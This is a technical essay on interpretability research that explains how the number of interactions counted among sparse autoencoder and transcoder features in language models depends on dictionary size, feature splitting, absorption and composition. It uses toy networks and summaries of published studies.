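# How interaction counts among learned features change with dictionary size

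## What is counted when learned features are said to interact?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained neural network by dividing its internal activity into parts and working out how the parts affect one another. In work on language models, the parts are now mostly learned features. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Polish surnames or Chinese text. Researchers train a second model to find a list of features, called a dictionary, and they choose the dictionary's size beforehand. The size they choose greatly affects how many interactions between features there are to count.

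*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studies eight dictionaries, all for layer 8 of the small language model GPT-2 Small. The smallest dictionary has 768 features, which gives 294,528 possible pairs, and the largest has 98,304, which gives about 4.8 billion, even though the model is the same. A larger dictionary tends to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting.

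The increase is much smaller when only pairs of features active at the same time are counted. On an average word or word-piece, about 35 features are active in the small dictionary and about 44 in the large one, which makes 595 and 946 pairs. This count rises by about 60 per cent between the two dictionaries, while the other count rises more than 16,000-fold. A statement that a network "has" a certain number of interactions therefore means little unless the dictionary and the test are specified.

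### How a dictionary is built

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. The list at a given layer is the activation vector, x. Its individual entries rarely have a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron of a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They therefore rewrote the activation vector as a sum of more specific directions:

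x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its activation on the current token, b is a fixed offset, and m is the dictionary size. On any one token, nearly all activations are zero.

The usual tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has two halves. An encoder computes the feature activations from x, and a decoder rebuilds x from them:

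f(x) = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = D·f(x) + b

E and D are matrices, e and b are vectors of constants, and σ is a function that sets negative values (in some designs small positive ones too) to zero. The columns of D are the directions d₁ to dₘ. In the general form that Leask and colleagues give, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f(x))

sometimes with an auxiliary term that revives features which have stopped activating. The squared distance penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. S penalises the use of many features at once, often through the sum of their activations, and λ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for sparsity. Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest activations.

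L0 is the average number of features active on one token. The figures of 35 and 44 above are L0 values. A researcher can raise m a great deal while L0 hardly changes. The training loss does not measure interactions or what later layers do with x. Researchers count interactions after training, among features that training selected because they reconstruct activations using few active features per token.

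An SAE describes the network's state at one point. It does not describe the computation between one point and the next, and much of that computation happens in the MLP sublayers, the parts of each layer that transform every token's vector separately and nonlinearly. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a close relative of the SAE for this purpose. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP sublayer and predicts the output:

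z(x) = ReLU(Ex + e)

TC(x) = D·z(x) + b

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·‖z(x)‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ‖z(x)‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations. The matrices have the same roles as before, and only the target has changed. Since the transcoder's features replace the whole nonlinear sublayer, a researcher can use linear algebra to follow the effect of one feature on a feature in a later layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature receives input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest in the paper, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features.

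### Five counts on four features

An invented network with four features is enough to separate the things people count. Features A and B belong to an early layer. A is active when a negation applies to the current word, and B is active on words of praise. C and D belong to a later layer and stand for a favourable and an unfavourable opinion. A and B are either 0 or 1, and the later features follow from them:

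C = ReLU(B − 1.2A)

D = ReLU(0.8A + 0.4B − 0.9)

The whole corpus consists of three tokens.

| Token | Active features |
|---|---|
| "good" in "a good film" | B, C |
| "good" in "not a good film" | A, B, D |
| "slept" in "I have not slept" | A |

L0 is 2 here, the average of two, three and one.

**Possible pairs.** A set of m features has m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs and m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 possible triples, so four features form 6 pairs and 4 triples. These counts depend only on m, so they would be the same for an untrained network. They measure how many combinations there are to check in an exhaustive search.

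**Co-active pairs.** This count includes only pairs of features that are active on the same token. In the three-token corpus, four of the six pairs are active together: A and B, A and D, B and C, and B and D. Of the triples, only A, B and D are. The count depends on the corpus as well as the dictionary. Without "not a good film", it would fall from four pairs to one. A pair can also be counted even if neither feature influences the other.

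**Virtual weights above a threshold.** The coefficients in the two formulas for C and D are fixed connection strengths. For a real network with transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues compute each strength as the dot product of the direction in which the earlier feature writes (its column of the decoder matrix D) and the direction to which the later feature responds (its row of the encoder matrix E). The calculation uses no text. The toy network has four such weights, −1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 on their absolute size keeps three, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps two.

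However, a weight's size is an uncertain guide to whether it matters. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined the direct weights from the token "IN" to possible next tokens in a one-layer transformer. The largest weight goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Counting the weights above a size threshold would include this one, although it only ever makes the model's predictions worse.

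**Connections active on one prompt.** One can instead count only the connections that are active on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the source feature's activation by the virtual weight and draw the result as an edge in a graph of the features active on that prompt. In the toy network, "a good film" gives one edge between features, from B to C with strength 1.0. "Not a good film" gives two, from A to D (0.8) and from B to D (0.4). These add up to 1.2, and subtracting the constant 0.9 gives D an activation of 0.3. "I have not slept" gives none because no later feature is active.

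The strongest weight in the network, from A to C, appears in none of these graphs because it keeps C at zero, and by default the graphs contain only active features. Ameisen and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, since an explanation may depend on a feature that other features have suppressed. Fixed weights have the opposite weakness, because they include links that no text ever uses. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding such links was the main reason for studying single-prompt graphs.

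**Non-additive interactions.** The remaining count concerns joint effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, choose an output to measure, call it g, and subtract the contributions of selected features from the activation vector while leaving everything else in place, including the part that the SAE failed to rebuild. They then run the rest of the network and record g. For two features the interaction is

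g(A,B) − g(A) − g(B) + g(none)

where g(A) is the output with A kept and B removed, and so on. If the two effects simply add up, the result is zero.

Let g be C − D, a score for how favourable the sentence is. The score is 0 with neither A nor B, 0 with A alone, 1.0 with B alone, and −0.3 with both. The interaction is therefore −0.3 − 0 − 1.0 + 0 = −1.3. Adding the separate effects would predict a favourable score of 1.0, but the actual score is slightly unfavourable. Ma and colleagues' test compares features at the same layer, so the only pairs here are A–B and C–D. The score depends linearly on C and D, so their interaction is zero and the count is one.

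For a triple, the same calculation takes the effect of all three features, subtracts the effects of the three pairs, adds the effects of the three single features, and subtracts the effect of the empty case. The order of an interaction is the number of features involved.

Unlike the other counts, this one depends on the choice of output and on the background, meaning which other features stay in place during the test. If g is the activation of D alone, for example, A and B interact with strength +0.3 instead of −1.3. Because the background matters, Ma and colleagues average over many backgrounds. They test only the 16 most active features on each prompt, sampling 384 of the 65,536 combinations in which those features can be kept or removed. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, so the count cannot exceed 120 per prompt, whatever the dictionary size.

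### Connections without interactions, and the reverse

The literature uses "interaction" for both of the last two things. Ameisen and colleagues use "direct feature-feature interactions" to mean linear edges, while Ma and colleagues use "interaction" to mean what is left over after the linear effects. A linear network can therefore have interactions in the first sense but none in the second.

Without ReLU, the toy network has C = B − 1.2A and D = 0.8A + 0.4B − 0.9. All four virtual weights are unchanged. The score C − D is now 0.6B − 2A + 0.9, which gives 0.9 with neither feature, −1.1 with A, 1.5 with B and −0.5 with both. The interaction is −0.5 + 1.1 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 0. It is zero whenever the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the activations, because each feature then adds a fixed amount whether or not the others are present.

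Ma and colleagues prove this for any number of selected features and use it to check their measurements. When they replaced the rest of the network with an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), their measure of non-additivity was zero to within numerical error. With the real remaining layers, the median over prompts was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though often small. So real networks have non-additive interactions between SAE features, but adding up the separate effects is still a fair approximation in many of those settings.

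The original toy network also shows the reverse case. A and B are in the same layer and have no connection to each other, but they interact strongly because both feed the thresholds of C and D later in the network. A complete list of connections would include the ones that produce this effect, but counting them would not give the number of non-additive interactions.

Ameisen and colleagues make the single-prompt graphs linear by holding fixed the network's normalisation factors and its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. The incoming edges of a feature then add up exactly to its input, and the only remaining nonlinearity is the feature's threshold. The graphs therefore don't show how the attention patterns came about. Attention depends on products of a feature at one token with a feature at another, so its natural unit is a pair of features,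 and Ameisen and colleagues expect complexity to grow quadratically if the graphs include these pairs.

### Why anyone wants the number

Bricken and colleagues aim to understand what each component does and how the components interact, and to reason from that about the behaviour of the whole network. Turner and colleagues want to be able to read a neural network "the way we read a computer program". On this view an explanation consists of a list of features and a list of interactions, and the second list is usually much longer. Whether a person or another program could ever check that list depends on its length. The one-layer transformer of Turner and colleagues has 2.9 million parameters. Rewriting it as virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million weights. The increase might be worthwhile if the longer list were also much easier to understand,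 but any such explanation has to justify it.

It also matters whether the count reflects the network itself or the way someone divided up its activations. If the network contains billions of separate joint effects, a better dictionary won't remove them, and the hope of reading the whole network is probably misplaced. If the billions come from the division, a different one might give a short list. Researchers can't settle this by comparing the dictionary with the network's true features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that those features are usually unknown and can only be estimated.

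## How do the features change when the dictionary grows?

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, its features can differ from the smaller dictionary's in four ways. A broad feature may split into narrower ones. A novel feature may appear for something the smaller dictionary missed. A composed feature may stand for a combination of things the smaller dictionary represented separately. A general feature may also remain but stop firing on the tokens that a more specific feature now covers, which researchers call absorption.

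Splitting, absorption and composition overlap, although *Tree SAE* (2026) treats them as separate problems. For example, a feature for "the" in topology papers is both a narrower version of "the" in mathematics and a combination of "the" and "topology". The choice of description matters for counting interactions, because a truly narrower feature may have connections of its own, while a combination mostly repeats the connections of its parts.

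### From one base64 feature to many

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. One example was base64, which writes arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. The smallest dictionary has a single base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of such strings. The middle one has three, which together seem to cover the same tokens. One fires more on letters and another more on digits. The researchers saw no obvious rule for the third until they noticed that its strongest examples decode to ordinary text, unlike those of the other two. The largest dictionary has many more base64 features.

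These narrower features also differ in what they predict. The digit feature gives much less weight to digits as the next token, which the researchers attribute to how the model splits text into tokens. Two digits in a row would usually form one token, so a single-digit token suggests that something else comes next. Features for the word "the" also differ in their predictions. The 512-feature dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In the 16,384-feature dictionary, a feature for "the" in machine-learning text favours "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in abstract algebra and topology favours "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

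From this, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which dictionary learning would return if there were no limit on dictionary size. Many true features would lie close together in activation space because they have similar effects on the network. A small dictionary would summarise them with fewer, less specific features. If so, the choice of dictionary size would matter less than it seems to. In their own diagrams, though, the refinement was "more complex than a tree", since features from one dictionary could both split and merge to form the features of the next.

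### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of atomic features, meaning features that can't be divided into simpler ones. To test completeness, they invented stitching, in which they add one feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, but if it rises, the combined dictionary is representing the same information twice, so its reconstruction overshoots.

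Trying every combination of features would take too much computation, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. For each feature in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, features with a maximum similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, while more similar ones tended to increase it. They therefore called features below 0.7 novel features and those above it reconstruction features.

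About 43 per cent of the features in the second-smallest dictionary (657 of 1,536) are novel compared with the 768-feature dictionary. One of them fires on "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's average error is 3.29, against 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error also rises on those tokens, but only from 2.23 to 2.52. The pattern is similar when averaged over all 657 novel features. The remaining 879 features represent roughly the same information as the old 768, so at these small sizes most of the added features seem to capture new information and few seem to come from splitting.

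The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and the researchers used 0.4 for two dictionaries of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The exact value matters because it affects how combined features are classified. A feature that combines two perpendicular directions in equal parts has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of them, and just counts as a reconstruction feature. A combination of three has a similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, and would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary already had all three parts. Such cases are probably a minority, since features below the threshold usually did improve the reconstruction, but they mean that 657 is not an exact count of new concepts.

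For the reconstruction features, Leask and colleagues linked features across the two dictionaries when their similarity exceeded the threshold. Each connected group is a family, and they could swap its members in the smaller dictionary for the corresponding members from the larger one. They moved in steps from 768 features to 12,288 by adding the novel features and then swapping the families. Adding novel features raised the number of active features per token, while swapping families lowered it on average, so the larger dictionary represents the same content more sparsely. In some families, one feature from the smaller dictionary corresponds to two narrower features in the larger one, which is ordinary splitting. In others, a single feature in the larger dictionary is similar to several in the smaller one, which simple splitting would not produce.

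Novel features keep appearing in much larger dictionaries. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They report a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for it. A dictionary's nominal size can overstate the number of active features, since about 65 per cent of the features in their largest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

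### Taking a feature apart

Some child features had several parents, which suggested that large dictionaries contain compound features. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It reconstructs each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-features for the Android operating system include mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

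The researchers then tested whether a feature could be identified from its parts. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe each meta-feature. Given only the descriptions of one feature's parts, the same model had to pick that feature out of five candidates. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 features, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. The meta-features also resemble the ordinary features of a small dictionary. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from a normal SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

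Many features in the large dictionary are therefore roughly combinations of features from a small one. The meta-SAE explains only 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions. The rest could be further parts that 2,304 meta-features can't express, or information specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task. Their experiments cover two fairly small language models and no dictionaries with millions of features.

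### When "starts with S" misses "short"

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still looks correct. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies the letter from the activation vector, and compared it with the best-matching SAE feature. Across the published Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, the SAE features never did as well as the probes.

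In one dictionary of about 16,000 features at layer 3, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies this word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation vector.

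Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model. They set features to zero one at a time and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. On "short", removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they repeated the test after taking out only the part of feature 1085 that points along the probe direction, the effect disappeared. The model's information about the first letter of "short" therefore came from a feature that people would label as the word "short".

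Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including several hundred published ones and some trained for the study on two other small models. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. The study's measure probably understates the problem, because it requires the general feature to be completely inactive and a single other feature to have a much larger effect than the rest. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the letter information to another token.

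Ordinary splitting can be less harmful than absorption. In a layer 0 dictionary, the same researchers found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L", which can be combined to recover the general concept. Absorption leaves gaps that don't follow a simple rule like letter case. A connection from "starts with S" to the answer "S" then explains only part of the mechanism, and a full account needs another connection for each word whose feature has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues warn that describing a behaviour may take many more features than expected.

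### Why sparse training leads to narrow features

The sparsity penalty explains much of this. Suppose an activation vector contains two perpendicular directions, u and v, each with strength 1. Two features, one for each direction, would have activations totalling 2. A single feature along the diagonal, (u + v)/√2, rebuilds exactly the same vector with an activation of √2, about 1.41. Designs that limit the number of active features also favour the diagonal feature, because it replaces two active features with one. It takes up one more place in the dictionary, but this matters less as the dictionary grows.

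Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, pointed out that when two common concepts often occur together and a third concept is rare, a three-feature dictionary might use its last feature for the common combination and leave out the rare concept. Adding a fourth feature may not help, because if the two common concepts occur in varying proportions, training may use the extra feature for a combination in another proportion.

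The case for absorption is similar. Chanin and colleagues take a parent direction p and a perpendicular child direction c, where the child never occurs without the parent. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. On tokens with both, the parent feature has activation 1 − δ, and the child feature has activation 1 and direction c + δp. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

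which is perfect for any δ. The average sum of activations is

P(both)·(2 − δ) + P(parent alone)

and this falls steadily as δ rises. In their toy experiment the parent was present 25 per cent of the time and the child 5 per cent, so full absorption lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.25. An SAE trained on this data did learn the absorbed solution, even though it had exactly as many features as the data had true directions. When the true directions occurred independently, it recovered all of them. The proof lets the child's direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent. If every direction must have length 1, as in many SAEs, the saving on each shared token shrinks from 1 to about 0.59 but does not vanish.

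When the strength of the parent varies, the parent feature often fires weakly alongside the child, as a correction. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. In one example, both directions were present at full strength, but the parent feature had an activation of only 0.22.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a more general condition. He sets the encoder aside and considers the best possible dictionary for the usual training objective, with directions of length 1 and a penalty on the sum of activations. At an optimum, no small change to the activations can lower the loss. For a pair of features i and j, this restricts how their directions and activations may relate. Subtract from each activation of j its average, and divide by the size of the lowest resulting value, so that j has the value −1 whenever it is silent. Then

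−cos θ must lie within the range of j's rescaled activation on tokens where i is off

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Two independent, sparse features pass easily, because j can still be anywhere between silent and strong when i is off.

Now let i be "dog" and j be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means the two directions are the same and there is only one feature. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both the parent and the child. It can remove the overlap by splitting, which gives each breed its own feature, or by absorption, which replaces "dog" with something like "dog, but not labrador".

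Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of features. Violations appeared when he applied the SAE to text unlike its training data, such as French Wikipedia or code, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, a feature for French loan words fires rarely in English text but throughout French text, including every time a certain grammatical feature fires. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and he tested it only on pairs and samples of features. Still, the absence of a general "dog" feature from a large SAE is weak evidence that the network lacks a general representation of dogs, because the training objective would remove such a feature either way.

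The same theory counts against the literal form of the 2023 conjecture. If there is no penalty for adding features to the dictionary, any token that activates two features can be represented more sparsely by a single feature that points in its exact direction. Dorrell shows that, for a wide enough dictionary, one optimal solution has a separate feature for every data point. An unlimited dictionary would then be closer to a catalogue of its training data than to a list of the network's concepts. The conjecture could still be roughly right for dictionaries of the sizes people train in practice.

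### Are the finest features real or compound?

Two readings of split features have been in competition since early 2024. On the reading of Bricken and colleagues, the network really has many closely packed features, and a small dictionary blurs them together. Till proposes instead that the network has separate directions for "the", "mathematical prose" and "topology", roughly perpendicular to one another, and that the SAE merges them to save on the penalty. (Some features may fit neither picture, because they divide up a continuous curve.)

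Much of the evidence is consistent with features being either basic units or compounds. A feature for "the" in machine-learning papers predicts "dataset" whether it is a basic unit or a compound that includes "machine learning". Split features could point in similar directions either because the network treats them alike or because they share a part. Reproducibility doesn't settle the question either, because the same objective applied to similar data could well produce the same compounds twice. When Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two transformers with different random seeds, the typical feature had a close match, with a median activation correlation of 0.72.

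The meta-SAE results support the compound reading, but less strongly than the Einstein example suggests. Suppose a network stored twenty physicists as twenty separate but similar directions. A meta-SAE would probably find what the directions have in common, and someone would label it "scientist", even if the network never used that component by itself. Till suggested a different test, which is to penalize feature directions that are not perpendicular and measure how much the reconstruction worsens. If the network's own features are close to perpendicular, it should worsen only a little. A commenter on his post tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 features. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, with about 18 active features per token instead of 17. This small drop fits the compound reading, but it comes from one quick experiment.

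I find the toy models the most convincing evidence, because their true directions are known and training still produces merged features. The appearance of ever finer features is therefore weak evidence that the finest ones are real. This doesn't show that every fine feature is a compound, and nearly half of the variance in the meta-SAE experiment remains unexplained.

A small dictionary undercounts interactions if the finest features are real, and a larger one overcounts them if those features are compounds. In the first case, the small dictionary's one connection from the feature for "the" in mathematics averages many distinct connections, and a larger dictionary should reveal strengths that no combination of coarser features could have predicted. In the second case, if an earlier feature writes in the direction a·u + b·v, its virtual weight to any later feature is exactly a times the weight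 from u plus b times the weight from v. The hundred features for "the" would then contribute long lists of weights that a much shorter list could reproduce.

Compounds can also make an interaction disappear. In the toy network of negation and praise, suppose a larger dictionary has a feature for "negated praise", which fires on "good" in "not a good film" in place of the two original features. Negation and praise are then never active together, so their joint effect of −1.3 no longer appears as an interaction. Instead, the new feature has an effect of −0.3 by itself. The number of non-additive pairs falls from one to zero, even though the network has not changed.

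A fixed threshold can also lower a count. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests that a larger dictionary may represent a concept as the sum of several narrower features, each with only part of the original effect, so that fewer of them pass the test. The paper offers this to explain why the pass rate was lower in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features, than in Google's Gemma-2-9B, with 16,384. Since these are different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of dictionary size. The stitching experiments also provide evidence against this explanation, since the larger dictionaries used fewer active features on average for the same content. If the narrower features fire on different tokens instead of together, each can keep the original feature's full effect on its own tokens, and all of them may pass.

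## What does splitting do to the number of interactions?

Suppose feature A interacts with feature B in a small dictionary, and each splits into k children in a larger one. The number of interactions between A's children and B's children may then be k², k, one or, under a fixed threshold, zero. It depends on which children inherit the interaction and on how the test measures the interaction's size. The effect of inheritance on the number follows from simple counting and does not come from a paper.

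### From one pair to k², k or 1

If each feature splits into k children and every combination of children inherits the interaction, one interaction among r features becomes k^r interactions. Negation and praise, the two early features of the toy network, would probably behave like this. If negation splits into "not", "never" and "hardly", and praise into "good", "clever" and "charming", each negation can reverse each kind of praise, so one interaction becomes nine. An interaction among three features that each split in three would become 27.

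The children may instead be matched one to one. For example, attention relates a feature for opening brackets to a feature for closing brackets on another token. If both split into round, square and curly versions, the round opening feature matters for the round closing feature but hardly for the square closing one. One interacting pair then becomes three, or k if each feature splits into k. An interacting triple whose children all match by type also becomes k triples, one per type.

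An interaction can also belong to a single combination of children. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) uses the example of "raining cats and dogs", whose words together mean "heavy rain", a meaning that disappears if any of them is missing. A small dictionary might have one feature for weather and one for pets, and the two might interact only because of this phrase. After both features split, only one weather feature and one pet feature interact, so the count is still one.

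| Children that inherit | One pair becomes | One triple becomes | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | k² | k³ | 2 for pairs, 3 for triples |
| Matched one to one | k | k | 1 |
| One child of each parent | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If every feature splits into k, the dictionary grows from m to km features. If the interaction count grows by a factor c at the same time, its exponent is log c / log k, which is 2 when c is k², 1 when c is k, and 0 when c is 1. The exponent can also fall between these values. For example, if every feature splits into four and each child of A interacts with two of the four children of B, the one interaction between A and B becomes eight, which gives an exponent of 1.5.

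The number of possible pairs also grows with an exponent of 2, so the share of possible pairs that interact stays about the same under full inheritance and falls by a factor of k under one-to-one matching. A test that picked out a constant fraction of all pairs, for whatever reason, would also give an exponent of 2.

### What an exponent can show

Which pairs of children inherit the interaction depends partly on the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a feature by the set of inputs that activate it, and a group of features by the inputs that activate all of them together. Splitting A and B into k children each divides the inputs they share into a k by k grid, with one cell for each pairing of a child of A with a child of B. If a cell contains no text, nobody will find an interaction between its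 two children in a corpus. Even if a cell contains plenty of text, the two children's effects may simply add up, in which case they don't interact.

Small corpora make the exponent look lower than it is. Suppose A and B are both active on 100 tokens, and on each token one randomly chosen child of each fires. With ten children per parent there are 100 child pairs, of which about 63 will occur at least once. With thirty children per parent there are 900 pairs, but at most 100 can occur in 100 tokens, and on average about 95 will. Under full inheritance the count should rise ninefold, but the observed count rises by only about 50 per cent.

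The exponent also depends on how much of the dictionary's growth comes from splitting. In the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, the 879 reconstruction features average only 1.14 children for each of the original 768 features. Even with full inheritance, splitting would multiply the original pairs by 1.14², an increase of 31 per cent. Because the dictionary doubled, this gives an exponent of about 0.39. Any faster growth would have to come from the novel features. If these interact with the same share of other features as before, the overall exponent is 2 even though there has been little splitting.

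Unequal splitting can push the exponent above 2 for a while. Suppose a dictionary has ten features, and only two of them interact. If those two split into six each and the other eight do not split, the dictionary doubles to 20 features and the count rises from 1 to 36, an exponent of 5.2. The exponent cannot stay above 2 indefinitely, because the count cannot exceed the number of possible pairs. But unequal splitting matters when comparing two neighbouring sizes, since common features probably split more and take part in more interactions.

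The number of connections between layers depends on whether both dictionaries grow. If only the earlier layer's dictionary grows, full inheritance turns one connection into k, the same result as one-to-one matching when both grow. A researcher can therefore infer the inheritance pattern from an exponent only when most features split to a similar degree, the count excludes novel features, and the features at both ends come from enlarged dictionaries. The exponents that researchers have measured in trained language models mix these effects.

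### How a threshold changes the result

Most counts include only interactions above a certain size. Suppose the joint effect of A and B, averaged over all the text on which both are active, is 10, and the threshold is 2. The pair then counts as one interaction. If both features split in two, and every combination inherits the effect and occurs equally often, each of the four child pairs contributes a quarter of the average, or 2.5, and the count is four. If both split in three under the same conditions, each of the nine pairs contributes about 1.1 and the count is zero, even though the contributions add up to 10 in all three dictionaries.

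If two interacting features each split into k children and their average effect E spreads evenly over every pairing, the result is k² pairs of size E/k². These pass a threshold τ only while k is less than √(E/τ), which is 2.24 for an effect of 10 and a threshold of 2. If each child interacts only with its match, there are k pairs of size E/k, which pass the threshold up to a larger k. In the same example, all four pairs pass at k = 4 with effects of 2.5, but none pass at k = 5, where each effect is exactly 2. An interaction that belongs to only one child of each parent keeps the full effect of 10 and passes at any k.

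The effect size shrinks only because the average still covers all the parents' shared tokens. If the researcher instead averages each child pair's effect over the tokens on which that pair is active, every pair has an effect of 10, and the count goes from one to four to nine. Two papers could therefore examine the same dictionaries with the same threshold, and one could report nine interacting pairs while the other reports none, because they divide by different numbers of tokens.

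Children are rarely of equal size, and an unequal split can leave part of an interaction out of the count, as absorption shows. In the toy data of Chanin and colleagues, the specific concept is present in a fifth of the cases that have the general one. Suppose the general concept also has a joint effect of 10 with a third feature that occurs independently. After full absorption, the general feature fires on four fifths of its former tokens and keeps 8 of the 10. The specific feature takes over the remaining 2, which is not above the threshold, so the count stays at one and leaves out a fifth of the effect.

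With many interactions of different sizes, a fixed threshold can produce almost any exponent. Suppose the number of pairs with an effect above x is proportional to 1/x^α, so that a small α means relatively many large effects. If each pair becomes k² pairs of 1/k² the size, a child pair passes the threshold τ only if its parents' effect was above k²τ. The number of such parents is smaller by a factor of k^(2α), and each supplies k² child pairs. The count therefore changes by a factor of

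k² / k^(2α) = k^(2 − 2α)

and the exponent is 2 − 2α. For α = 1 the count stays the same at every dictionary size. For α = 2 it falls with an exponent of −2. For α = ½ it grows with an exponent of 1, which looks like one-to-one matching although every combination inherits the effect. Repeating the count with the threshold lowered by a factor of k² separates the two cases. Under full inheritance in equal parts, the count is then exactly k² times the original one.

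### Nine pairs that become nine features

The inheritance patterns above are based on each child having one parent. Leask and colleagues describe a simple case in which a child has two. A network represents three shapes (circle, square, triangle) in three colours (red, green, blue). A small dictionary has six features, one for each colour and shape, and two of them are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary may have nine features, one for each combination, which the sparsity penalty favours because only one is active for a blue square.

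The paper does not count interactions in this example, but they are easy to add. Suppose "blue" alone raises some output by 1, "square" alone raises it by 2, and the two together raise it by 7. Their interaction is then 7 − 1 − 2 = 4. If the other eight colour-shape combinations also interact, the small dictionary has nine interacting pairs. In the large dictionary, the "blue square" feature raises the output by 7 on its own, so, as with "negated praise", there is no pair left to test. The same applies to the other combinations, so the nine second-order interactions become nine first-order effects.

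| Count | Six features | Nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 15 | 36 |
| Co-active pairs | 9 | 0 |
| Non-additive pairs | 9 | 0 |
| Direct effects on the output | 6 | 9 |

The same dictionary change more than doubles one count and reduces another to zero. With a third attribute, such as three sizes, composition would replace nine features and up to 27 interacting triples with 27 composed features. Ordinary splitting multiplies the number of interactions of a given order, while composition lowers the order of the interactions.

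The joint effects are still there in the nine numbers. To find out whether colour and shape combine additively, one can compare four composed features:

(blue square − blue circle) − (red square − red circle)

If this is zero for every choice of two colours and two shapes, the effects of colour and shape just add up. Only four of these comparisons are independent, (3 − 1) × (3 − 1), so the count of nine pairs in the small dictionary was already too high. Because every input has exactly one colour and one shape, adding 1 to each of the three interactions that involve "blue" and subtracting 1 from the effect of "blue" alone gives the same output for every coloured shape. The value of 4 for blue and square depends on measuring "blue" with no shape present, an input that never occurs in the data.

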